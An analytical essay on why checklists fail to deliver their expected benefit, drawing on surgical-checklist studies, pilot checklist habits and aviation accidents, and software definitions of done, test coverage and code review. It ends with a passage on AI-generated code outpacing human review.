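If poor use explains the null results, patients should do better when teams complete more of the checklist, and several studies have found that they do. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists Don't Always Lead to Improvement* (2014) summarises a study by van Klei and colleagues (2012), in which adjusted mortality fell by 15% after a hospital introduced the WHO checklist. Patients whose teams completed the whole checklist did better than those whose teams completed part of it or none. The same source describes research by de Vries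 and colleagues (2010) on SURPASS, a much longer checklist that covers care before, during and after surgery. Complications were less common among patients whose teams had completed at least 80% of the items.

Urbach and colleagues cite van Klei's study as strong evidence that surgical teams use the checklist most often for low-risk patients and omit it most often in emergencies. Because of this pattern alone, patients can have much better outcomes when the checklist is used, even if it has no effect.

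A hypothetical hospital performs 9,000 planned and 1,000 emergency operations a year and uses a checklist that has no effect. The death rate is 0.5% for planned operations and 5% for emergencies, so 95 patients die each year. Teams complete the checklist in 80% of the planned operations but only 20% of the emergencies.

The death rate is then 0.6% in operations with a completed checklist (46 of 7,400) and 1.9% in the rest (49 of 2,600), so completion appears to cut deaths by two-thirds. If a researcher compared the 0.6% with the previous year's overall rate of 0.95%, the checklist would appear to have cut deaths by about a third. Only a comparison of all operations in both years would correctly show no change.

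Researchers can adjust for whether an operation was an emergency, and in this example that would solve the problem. Other differences are harder to adjust for. A well-run team with enough nurses may complete its checklists and also notice a bleeding patient sooner. A patient may look unusually ill on the morning of a planned operation, and everyone in the room may see this and hurry, but the hospital's records may not show how ill the patient looked.

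A complication can also cause an incomplete checklist. A team rushing a patient to intensive care, for example, may skip the sign-out. Researchers who define full use as completing all three parts will count such patients as evidence that incomplete use is dangerous. They could avoid this by looking only at the parts that come before the incision.

These comparisons are hard to interpret, as the Norwegian data show. The published percentages imply that about 15% of the 820 operations with partial or no checklist use led to complications, compared with 11.5% of those with full use and 19.9% of operations before the checklist was introduced. Full use was associated with better outcomes, as Leape would expect, but patients whose teams did not fully use the checklist also did better than patients before its introduction. Partial use may have helped them, the mix of specialties may have changed,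 or something else may have improved.

Comparisons of whole periods, before and after a checklist's introduction, are less prone to the selection problem. The eight-hospital study avoids it by enrolling consecutive patients whether or not their teams completed the checklist. Van Klei's 15% reduction after the checklist's introduction is also more informative than the comparison by completion. A reduction of that size is well within the range consistent with the Ontario data, so the two studies may have measured the same modest benefit. If so, there is little or no difference between their results for poor use in Ontario to explain.

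### Other explanations

Surgical death rates have fallen for many reasons, so a checklist can appear to reduce deaths in a before-and-after study even if it has no effect. This might explain why some studies found a benefit, but not why the Ontario study didn't, since a falling trend would have made the checklist there look more effective than it was. In the SURPASS study, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients with the checklist, while outcomes at comparison hospitals without it did not change, which gives some reason to doubt that trends explain all the favourable results.

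Short follow-up is a weak explanation for the null results. The SURPASS study used three-month periods, as the Ontario study did, and found large benefits. The eight-hospital study began collecting its second round of data in the first week of checklist use. The Ontario study of children covered a whole year, starting about a year after the province made the checklist compulsory, and still found no benefit.

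Low initial risk is a more plausible explanation. Patient Safety Solutions points out that Ontario's death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the SURPASS hospitals after theirs had improved. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that a checklist may be limited in what it can achieve where serious complications are already rare. Low risk alone would not have hidden a large proportional benefit in a study of more than 200,000 operations. Hospitals must already have prevented most of the complications a checklist can prevent, and those remaining must have had other causes. This fits Urbach's point about long-established safety measures, but fits less well with the fall in complications at the high-income hospital where the tracked measures were already near 94%.

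Training that accompanied the checklist may also explain much of the benefit. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study by Bliss and colleagues (2012) in which 23.6% of earlier patients had an adverse event, compared with 15.9% after team training alone and 8.2% when the team also used a checklist. Taken at face value, half of the improvement came from the training. But the last group includes only operations where the team used the checklist, so the selection problem may have exaggerated the checklist's share.

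In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, so training wasn't entirely lacking. But most hospitals seem not to have adapted the checklist to local needs. Of the 92 that supplied a copy, only 9 had customised it. Leape thought this showed that staff had not made the checklist their own, and Patient Safety Solutions likewise suspects that a change in culture matters more than the checklist. The Norwegian results count somewhat against this view. Complications fell, but a separate evaluation by Haugen and colleagues during the trial found no improvement in safety culture.

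Finally, the early results may have been partly luck. Large effects in small studies often shrink in larger replications, and hospitals with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of a systematic review by Treadwell and colleagues (2014), only 10 of 21 studies of checklist introduction reported patient outcomes.

Poor use probably reduced the benefit in Ontario, but there is little reason to think it explains the whole difference. A checklist with a modest effect would have produced similar results in hospitals that already did most of the steps on it. Both explanations can be true, and the existing data are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

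### A trial of better use

In many countries every hospital has to use the checklist, so researchers can no longer compare hospitals with and without it. They could instead randomly assign hospitals to continue as before, to get intensive coaching to improve how teams use the checklist, or to get general teamwork training that doesn't mention it. They would measure checklist use in all three groups with video recordings or unannounced observers, and would count complications in every operation, including those where the team skipped the checklist.

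If coaching improved both use and outcomes, and did so more than teamwork training, the case that poor use explains the missing benefit would be much stronger. If teams used the checklist far better but complications stayed the same, the checklist probably had little left to prevent in those hospitals. Researchers could also track the steps in between, such as whether more patients received antibiotics on time and whether infections then fell. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) investigated such a chain in *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, hypothesising that high-quality use improves care and thereby reduces complications.

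Such a trial would need about 37,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in complications from Ontario's starting rate, and about 210,000 in each group for a 10% reduction in deaths. Both numbers would be higher in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers could not observe that many operations, but they could observe a random sample at each hospital and take the outcomes from routine records.

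## Habit, expectation and deliberate omission in the cockpit

A coach can improve how a team uses its checklist only if they understand why trained, willing people leave checks undone or do them in a way that would not reveal a fault. Researchers who study airline pilots have tried harder to explain these lapses than surgical observers, who have mostly counted them.

In August 2005, a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual. Maintenance staff had apparently left it that way, and the pilots should have switched it back to automatic. They missed it while preparing the cockpit and during the checklists before engine start and after take-off. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died. Dismukes and Berman (2010) begin their study for NASA, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, with this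 accident and ask how the pilots could have missed the switch during both checklists.

### How a pilot can answer without checking

Suppose a pilot hears the challenge "flaps". He set the flaps himself a few minutes ago, and on hundreds of earlier flights he found them where they should be. They are almost certainly right, so he expects to see the correct setting before he looks.

He then looks only briefly. According to Dismukes and Berman, a person whose eyes rest on an item for less than 300 milliseconds cannot process it adequately, and a hurried glance can easily be that short.

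When a glance gives a pilot too little information, he fills in the rest from expectation and "sees" the flaps in the right position. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed had looked at a wrongly set control, seen it as correct and answered the checklist accordingly. Memory can also mislead a pilot. He may clearly remember moving the flap lever, but the memory may be from his previous flight, perhaps only a few hours earlier.

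After thousands of repetitions, a pilot responds to "flaps" without thinking, much as people respond to "how are you?" with "fine". He may not realise that he has answered without checking.

Finally, a pilot who stops checking the flaps rarely experiences anything that would correct him, whereas one who handles the controls badly knows it at once from a bounced landing. Suppose the flaps are wrong at the challenge once in every 5,000 departures. A pilot who makes 400 departures a year and never looks would give a false answer about once in 12 years. Even then, a warning horn would normally sound when he opened the throttles.

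Dismukes and Berman call their explanations "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible". They drew on established research into attention and memory but did not ask the crews they observed what they had been thinking. Pilots also have more innocent reasons to answer without looking. Written procedures are often vague about whether a pilot must look at a control again or may rely on having just set it. A few items, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear, can only be answered from memory.

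### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Berman, an airline pilot and experienced safety observer, watched crews from a spare seat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines. He noted every departure from the airline's written procedures, however minor. Some may have been sensible in the circumstances, so he and Dismukes call them all deviations rather than errors.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were in monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions), 314 were in the primary procedures for operating the aircraft, and 194 were in checklist use. The checklist deviations fell into six types. The table also shows how many of them were trapped, meaning that someone noticed and corrected them.

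| Checklist deviation | Observed | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Using the checklist as a do-list instead of setting up the aircraft first | 48 | 1 |
| Answering without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Going through the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not starting the checklist | 13 | 10 |

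"Answering without looking" covers several behaviours. One first officer never raised his eyes from the card to the switches overhead, while a captain who answered "on" for an air supply that was off may well have looked at the switch. Berman used head direction to judge where pilots were looking, so he could have missed a sideways glance or counted a pilot as checking an instrument when the pilot was staring past it.

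Dismukes and Berman caution that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%. One airline's checklists for one aircraft type contained 80 challenges and 117 responses per flight. If that was typical, the 43 responses given without looking were about 0.6% of roughly 7,000. All 194 checklist deviations come to 1.6% of the challenges and responses, so their estimate of under 1% depends on counting several opportunities for error in each item. That is reasonable, because a pilot can fail to look, use the wrong words or skip the item. However, Berman must have missed some deviations because he was sometimes busy writing notes.

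The number of checklist deviations also varied widely between crews. Berman saw at most 2 on 31 flights and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Crews with more checklist deviations before take-off tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some crews were habitually less strict.

Flights running late did not have significantly more deviations, and neither did pilots in their first year in their aircraft type and position. But only 15 flights were late, and the airlines hired only experienced pilots, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of hurry or inexperience. Crews on their first day together did have more deviations, at 18.6 per flight compared with 13.9 for other crews.

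Someone caught and corrected only 18% of all deviations and 14% of those in checklist use. The 18% slightly understates the crews' performance, because 211 of the deviations were late or missing callouts, which nobody could correct once the time for the call had passed. Excluding these raises the figure only to about 22%, and 11 of the 161 corrections came from Berman himself. Other researchers have reported correction rates of 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman think their rate is lower partly because they recorded trivial deviations that others would have ignored.

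When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases. A forgotten checklist is fairly easy to notice because the other pilot expects to take part in it. But if a pilot answers a checklist item without looking, the other pilot will catch it only by watching the first pilot or checking the control.

When monitoring, captains trapped 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers trapped 12.1%. The observations cannot show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to correct a captain, a reluctance that training in speaking up is meant to address. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots of both ranks most often said they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention.

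They also traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 460 (89%) had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Only 5 of those 44 were checklist deviations, and only one involved a pilot answering without looking. Pilots who answered without looking therefore had almost no chance to learn from the consequences.

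### Length, order, interruption and wording

Degani and Wiener paid more attention to how the checklist itself encourages such habits. They watched 42 crews at one airline without telling them what the study was about, and took no notes in the cockpit. Their observations show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often.

Some pilots took out the checklist card at night but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the items from memory.

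Crews took shortcuts partly because checklists were long. Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before engine start, and many pilots complained of accidentally skipping items on long lists. To save time, crews set the controls as they read, which turned the checklist into a do-list. Some read out several challenges at once and got the answers back together. Degani and Wiener saw crews set controls this way only for less critical items, but they worried that the habit would spread to the critical ones. They accepted that when a list is shortened, nobody will catch a mistake in the items removed.

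A paper card does not mark the pilot's place, so Degani and Wiener recommend listing items in an order that follows the layout of the cockpit, which makes it harder to skip one. They also want the most critical items near the top, because a pilot normally starts a checklist at a quiet moment and the chance of an interruption grows as he works through it. Degani and Wiener would usually put the critical items first when the two principles conflict.

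The order of checklist items should also match what is happening outside the cockpit. One crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, put the item off and forgot it. They discovered the mistake about ten minutes after take-off and turned back. According to the incident report, crews finished this checklist before the fuel was on board in about 75% of the company's departures from Denver. The crew had done the check properly the first time and knew the fuel was not on board, but the card had no reminder to return to the item.

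An interruption can make a pilot lose his place in a checklist even when he has planned to pause. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 quit at 35,000 feet. During the climb, the first officer was running the checklist alone and meant to pause before the hydraulic pumps, which he needed to retract the flaps. The captain then called for the flaps, and air traffic control told the crew to change radio frequency. When the first officer returned to the checklist, he apparently left the centre fuel tank's pumps off. The engines emptied the wing tanks while the centre tank still held enough fuel for the whole flight. The crew restarted both engines at 12,000 feet.

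Like vague responses such as "set", items that cover several controls can cause problems. Dismukes and Berman found that the answer to such an item can be true but incomplete. For "hydraulics", the response "checked and on" was supposed to cover both the gauges on the front panel and the pump switches overhead, but some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman suggest requiring an answer for each part, though they admit this makes the list longer.

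Their general impression was that checklist design had improved considerably since Degani and Wiener's study. Pilots still answered checklist items without looking, so better design had not eliminated the habit. It may have made the habit less common, but nobody had measured the earlier rate.

### Deliberate omission and the Bedford accident

An omission is inadvertent if the pilot meant to do the check or believes he did it, and deliberate if he knew the check was required and chose not to do it. Dismukes and Berman, observing from the jumpseat, could rarely tell which kind an omission was. A captain who didn't call for a checklist might have been distracted, or might have been used to letting the first officer start it unprompted.

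On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) explains that the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. They would have found the problem if they had done the flight-control check, in which a pilot moves the controls through their full range before take-off. The aircraft's data recorder showed that they had also not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in that aircraft.

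Forgetting the gust lock was probably a slip. The crew cannot have done it habitually, because the aircraft cannot fly with the controls locked. But two professional pilots are unlikely to have forgotten the same check about 170 times. In a safety alert, the NTSB described the skipped checks as "intentional, habitual noncompliance".

An omission can be both intentional and habitual. AVweb's *NTSB*, a trade news article on the investigation, uses the term "procedural drift" for a gradual decline in following procedures. If the Bedford pilots drifted this way, they may have decided to skip the check on a few early flights and then stopped thinking about it. By May 2014 they had a long run of uneventful flights behind them, like the pilot who answers without looking. But that pilot sincerely believes he has checked the flaps, whereas the Bedford pilots could hardly have claimed, if asked, that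 they usually moved the controls. The NTSB found that they did not discuss checklists at all on the accident flight, so neither pilot gave even a false answer.

The aircraft had a technical safeguard against this error, which also failed. With the gust lock on, a mechanical stop should have kept the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to accelerate significantly. When investigators tested nine other Gulfstream IVs, the levers moved three to four times that far. The manufacturer had used a review of engineering drawings to show that the design met the rules, without a functional test.

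After the accident, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, to find out how often crews did not complete the check. The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and none of it before 2,923 (2.03%), so 17.66% of flights did not comply.

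Many of the partial checks would have prevented the Bedford accident. The analysts counted a check as partial if the crew moved at least one control surface, but not all of them, fully in both directions. The Gulfstream's gust lock holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so a pilot who tried to move any of them would have discovered the lock. For that fault, a partial check is substantive despite its low fidelity, but it could easily miss a fault in a single surface that the pilot didn't move. The 2.03% may also include some useful checks, since a pilot who moved every control most of the way, but none to its limit, would count as having done no check.

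NBAA attributes the omissions to complacency and a lack of professional discipline, but its data cannot show this. As the magazine Flying points out, the records were anonymous, so nobody could ask the crews why they had skipped the check. NBAA's own team noticed that manufacturers describe the check in different ways, and some pilots may have thought they had completed it. NBAA also published only monthly totals. A breakdown by crew would have shown whether a few crews almost never did the check, as in the Bedford case, or most crews missed it occasionally, which would suggest lapses.

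The accident seems to have had little lasting effect on other pilots. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before it and 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report, but was back to about 2% by the end of 2015. The overall rate of non-compliance was 17.66% until the final report came out in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. These figures may understate the problem in business aviation as a whole, because only about 1% of operators monitored their flight data, and those that did were probably more careful than most.

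### The Madrid accident, safeguard by safeguard

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had already taxied to the runway once that afternoon, but had returned to the ramp for repairs because a temperature probe was reading too high. They taxied out again after an hour's delay, according to Lacagnina (2012). Four safeguards should then have revealed that the flaps were retracted, but none did.

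CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the final report of Spain's accident investigation commission, states that the crew did not move the flap lever after starting the engines. They also did not do the cross-check of the lever and indicator lights that the after-start checklist required. No pilot would choose to take off in an airliner without flaps, so the crew almost certainly forgot the lever. They probably missed the cross-check inadvertently too, although a crew can forget to set a control and also be in the habit of rushing the checklist.

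The pilots also skipped the next safeguard, a take-off briefing on the taxi checklist during which they should have checked the flaps and slats again. CIAIAC lists the crew's teamwork as a contributing factor, since it did not prevent such departures from procedure when unscheduled interruptions disturbed their preparations.

At the final check before take-off, the copilot repeated the correct flap and slat values without checking them, according to *Spanair Flight 5022*, an encyclopaedia article that draws on a 2009 interim report. CIAIAC likewise found that the crew did not verify the actual position on the instruments. Of the safeguards, this check best fits the habit explanation. The copilot may not have looked at all, or he may have looked and seen what he expected. If the crew had set the flaps for the abandoned take-off, he may also have remembered that setting and mistaken it for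 the current one. A voice recording cannot show which of these happened.

The last safeguard was the MD-82's warning system, which should alert the crew if they begin a take-off without the right flap setting. It did not operate, and CIAIAC could not reliably establish why. A stall warning came once the aircraft was in the air, but the crew did not recognise it and made the stall worse.

The first three of the four safeguards relied on the same two people, who probably both believed the flaps were set. An interruption that makes a crew forget the flap lever can also make them skip the checklist item that would catch the mistake. If each safeguard instead had an independent 1% chance of failing, all four would fail together once in 100 million take-offs. The low average error rate that Dismukes and Berman estimate is less reassuring than it appears, because errors tend to cluster on bad days.

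The take-off warning had also failed on Delta Flight 1141 in 1988 and on Northwest Flight 255, which crashed near Detroit in 1987 after its crew took off without flaps. When the warning works, the crew abandons the take-off and there is no accident to investigate. Dismukes and Berman refer to many confidential reports of this. Crews must therefore miss the flaps on their checklists more often than the crashes alone suggest.

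### Countermeasures for habit and for deliberate omission

Telling pilots to be more careful will do little for those who think they are already checking. Most of the remedies both pairs of authors propose are meant to make the check deliberate again. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots touch or point to each control as they check it, as well as stating the actual value. They also recommend repeating a very few critical items, such as the flaps, on more than one checklist, and finishing critical checklists well before reaching the runway. Dismukes and Berman favour a slow, deliberate pace, and describe a procedure in which one pilot points to a newly entered altitude while the other confirms it aloud. Both pairs recommend redesigning procedures to reduce interruptions, and Dismukes and Berman see promise in electronic checklists.

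Any of these measures could become automatic. Some pilots touched the checklist card without reading it, so a gesture can become as automatic as a word, and the crews at Dallas and Madrid both stated the correct flap values although the flaps were not set. Pointing probably helps, because it is harder to point at a switch without looking than to say its name, but neither study tested this. Dismukes and Berman call for experiments to test their proposals.

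Their suggestions for feedback are more promising because they address the last step of the mechanism, in which nothing corrects the habit. An instructor could program a simulator with unexpected faults that a careful check would catch, or secretly ask one pilot to make an error and see whether the other notices. These planted faults would show pilots when they had answered "set" to something that was not set. With enough of them, an airline could also estimate the sensitivity of its checks. Researchers could use eye-tracking in training to show pilots how long they had looked at each item.

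Deliberate omission needs a different response, because the pilot already knows he is skipping the check. NBAA recommends that operators monitor their flight data, and such monitoring would have exposed the Bedford crew's practice long before the accident. Operators would still have to ask why crews skip a check. Dismukes and Berman saw that crews at one airline usually used the descent checklist as a do-list, and they suggest that the prescribed procedure may not suit real flights. If the airline disciplined each pilot for this, pilots might follow a bad procedure more closely.

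The NTSB also raised the possibility that pilots will keep skipping checks. It wrote that aircraft designers and regulators may need to reconsider how much protection they expect from routine checks if compliance is much lower than they have assumed.

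## Definitions of done and code review

Most software teams write their own definition of done, so they can reword an item that misses faults more easily than a nurse or pilot can. The wording matters because a developer can often complete an item as written without finding out whether the product works.

### Activity items and result items

Activity items, such as "tests written" or "code reviewed", record whether somebody did something, while result items, such as "these tests fail if the discount rule is reversed", record whether the work has a particular property.

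Suppose an online shop takes £10 off orders of £100 or more. In the Python code below, the first function calculates the price and the other two test it.

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total - 10
    return total

def test_runs():
    price(120)
    price(80)

def test_discount():
    assert price(120) == 110
    assert price(80) == 80
```

An `assert` statement makes a test fail if its condition is false. `test_runs` has no `assert` statements. It calculates two prices without checking either, so it passes unless the program crashes. A developer who had written only this test could truthfully tick "tests written" and even "all tests pass".

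Now suppose someone reverses the rule by typing `<` in place of `>=`, so that small orders get the discount and large ones don't. `test_runs` still passes. `test_discount` fails, because an order of £120 now costs £120. To check the result item, the developer reverses the rule on purpose, runs the tests and sees whether any of them fail. (Mutation testing automates this kind of experiment.)

A result item is good evidence only about the fault it names. Both tests would still pass if someone typed `>`, which denies the discount on an order of exactly £100. A developer can also tick a result item without trying the experiment, but a colleague who doubts the tick can run it. If the item says only "code reviewed", the colleague may find only that someone clicked "approve".

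Real definitions of done include both items that require an activity and items that require a result. For *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done* (2022), Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues collected 143 items from 24 practitioners. Tests were the most common subject, with 29 items, followed by code review and acceptance criteria with 15 each. "Manually tested on branch develop" requires an activity, and a developer could satisfy it by clicking around for a minute. "No TODOs in code" requires a result, which anyone can confirm by searching the code for the notes developers leave beside unfinished work.

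### Test coverage and fault detection

Some teams make "tests written" stricter by requiring a minimum level of test coverage, which is the share of the code that runs during the tests. This requirement wouldn't catch the error in the example, because `test_runs` covers 100% of the price function without detecting the reversed rule.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how well coverage predicts fault detection in larger programs. They took five Java programs with between 628 and 7,947 tests each and drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests. They then used a tool to make thousands of small changes to each program, one at a time, and recorded how many of these planted faults each set of tests caught.

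Test sets with higher coverage caught many more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught fell to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. It stayed higher for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, ranging from 0.46 to 0.85 depending on set size and coverage type.

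Inozemtseva and Holmes found a generally moderate correlation between coverage and the share of all planted faults that a set of tests caught. The correlation was low when they counted only faults in lines that the tests had run. This makes sense, because a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs, but it can run a line without checking the result. Coverage is therefore a useful warning when it is low but offers little reassurance when it is high. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use it to find untested code rather than as a target.

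Not all the evidence agrees. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe a study by Gopinath and colleagues of about 200 open-source programs, in which tests caught more faults in programs with higher coverage. Knowing the number of tests did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes suspect that the statistical model could not separate the influence of coverage from that of the number of tests. Another possibility is that teams that aim for high coverage also tend to write careful assertions. Coverage would then be a good sign of a careful team without making any single test better.

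Neither study tested what happens when a manager demands a coverage figure. The link between coverage and fault detection would probably weaken, because tests like `test_runs` are the easiest way to raise the figure.

### How a poor definition invites box-ticking

Kopczyńska and colleagues also surveyed 137 people who had used a definition of done in a recent project, most of them in Scrum teams. Of these, 128 (93%) considered it at least "rather valuable", including 88 who called it "definitely valuable". The benefit they reported most often was finishing pieces of work completely.

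The 93% figure is probably too high for software teams in general. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and online groups for agile enthusiasts, and about half of the 276 people who started the questionnaire gave up, most of them after the first question. Those who finished were presumably more interested in the subject than the average developer.

Even this sympathetic group reported many problems. The definition of done had infeasible items in 46% of projects, had incorrect items in 46%, was unwritten or unavailable in 47%, and kept growing in an uncontrolled way in 52%. These figures include problems that the respondent thought did little harm. The survey had no question about whether developers ticked items falsely, but each of these defects could plausibly lead them to do so.

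A team cannot honestly tick an item it cannot meet. Suppose its definition of done includes "no open defects", a real item from the survey, and its product has 300 known minor bugs. If the team followed the item literally, it could never call any work done, so it ticks the item and privately takes it to mean "no serious new defects". After a few months the team ticks the item automatically, and might do so even when there is a serious new defect.

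An incorrect item requires the wrong thing, such as a test on a type of phone the product no longer supports. The developer is right to skip the test, but if she ticks the item instead of having it removed, she gets used to ticking items she hasn't done and may later skip a necessary one that she thinks is pointless.

If the definition of done is unwritten, a developer checks her work from memory, like the pilots who recited their checklists without taking out the card. She may forget an item, and a colleague who hears "done" may assume it covers something she never considered.

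A definition of done gets longer when a team adds an item after every mistake and never removes one. Degani and Wiener saw airline crews take shortcuts through long checklists, and a developer with 40 items to confirm on the last afternoon of a sprint has a similar reason to tick them all at once.

Even more projects (75%) had items that were difficult or slow to verify, and 65% had items that were impossible to verify. One item was "all documentation updated". To check it properly, a developer would have to read all the documentation and compare it with the product. It's much quicker to remember updating one page and assume the rest is fine.

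In 59% of projects, respondents said that team members did not care about the definition of done and omitted some or all of its items. The answers don't show whether anyone then marked those items as complete. Respondents who reported this problem were somewhat less likely to say that the definition reduced released bugs. However, the same person answered both questions, and someone annoyed with the practice would probably rate both poorly.

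Better wording won't help much if developers are afraid to leave a box empty. In *How Scrum Adds Value to Achieving Software Quality?*, Alami and Krancher (2022) interviewed practitioners who had achieved better quality with Scrum, then studied two teams that had seen little improvement after more than two years, conducting 39 interviews in all. They attribute the successes partly to short cycles with regular inspection, and partly to collaboration, accountability, transparency and psychological safety (people can raise problems without fear).

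In one of the two disappointing cases, engineers were afraid to speak up. In the other, the team's leaders kept tight control and expected to hear "no bad news, only good news", and the developers became disengaged. On such a team, leaving "no open defects" unticked means delivering bad news. Alami and Krancher chose their cases by outcome, so the study offers possible reasons why Scrum helps some teams, but it doesn't measure how often fear is the obstacle.

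None of these software studies compares a team's ticked definition of done with what its members did, the way the surgical studies compare ticked forms with video recordings. The survey and the interviews rely on people's accounts of their own teams. A direct comparison should be easier in software than in an operating room, because a team's systems often record when a developer ran the tests, on which version, and what she changed afterwards. A researcher could compare the ticks in a sample of finished work with those records and repeat the checks that can still be repeated.

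### Reviewed and discussed

Code review leaves better records. A developer typically proposes a change as a pull request, a request to merge it into the shared code. The review tool records who approved the request, when, and with what comments. But the item "code reviewed" still requires only that a review take place, and the reviewer's approval looks the same whether she spent an hour on the change or ten seconds.

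McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, used such records to separate review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, from participation in the review. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: the application framework Qt and the graphics and image-analysis toolkits VTK and ITK. Their three measures of poor participation were the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share that reviewers had approved at more than 200 lines an hour, and the share on which no other team member had commented. They then counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release, and adjusted for characteristics such as the component's size and earlier defects.

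Review coverage helped to explain the number of defects in two of the four releases. To isolate participation, McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components in which every change had been reviewed. VTK had too few of these to analyse. In the other three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. Recorded compliance with review was 100% in all of these components, so it could not have distinguished between them.

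McIntosh and colleagues estimate that low review coverage is associated with up to two extra defects per component, and low participation with up to five. The figure of five applies to Qt 5.0.0 components in which at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors. For Qt components whose changes had too little discussion, the estimates were two or three defects. All these estimates are slightly high because the researchers rounded fractions up to whole defects.

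Review coverage can also look less useful than it is. In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the components with defects had full review coverage, but so did 90% of all components. Defects appeared in 18% of the fully reviewed components and 23% of the others. In Qt 5.1.0 the gap was much wider, 11% against 35%.

All these results are correlations. Some of the least-discussed Qt components existed only to support an older version of the product, and McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the team's attention had moved elsewhere. Such neglect could produce both silent reviews and defects. A silent reviewer is also not necessarily careless, since they may read every line of a change and have nothing to add, much as the Copenhagen staff checked the pulse oximeter without saying so. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015),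 also linked quality to the reviewer's expertise, which a count of comments does not measure.

A result item is harder to write for a review than for a test, because a good review may find nothing wrong. One option is to ask the reviewer a question she can answer only by reading the change, such as what a customer pays on an order of exactly £100. This resembles the rule that a pilot should state the flap setting instead of saying "set".

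### Review when AI tools write most of the code

A reviewer who has twice as many changes to read must spend more time, read less carefully or leave some to others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and records of AI use for 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

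The 564 developers who were active for at least three months opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
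|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled, so reviewers seem to have handled most of the extra work by approving it without comment. However, part of the decline in human review came from a company decision about who should check, not from reviewers pretending to check. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

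Meanwhile, two common measures of quality changed little. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A manager might conclude that reviewers were still catching the same problems as before.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion because it depends partly on the reviewers themselves. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would stay high. Careful review may not change the rate either, since developers usually fix the mistakes reviewers catch and then merge the corrected version. The rate also depends heavily on who submits the request. In a study of 40,214 pull requests, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the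 submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether a request was merged, for both human developers and AI agents.

Reverts are more informative because they come after review, but they include only the faults that somebody notices and decides to undo. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, and 50 of them contain a serious fault when they reach review. The reviewers catch 40. Users soon notice 5 of the other 10, and the team reverts those 5, so the revert rate is 0.5%.

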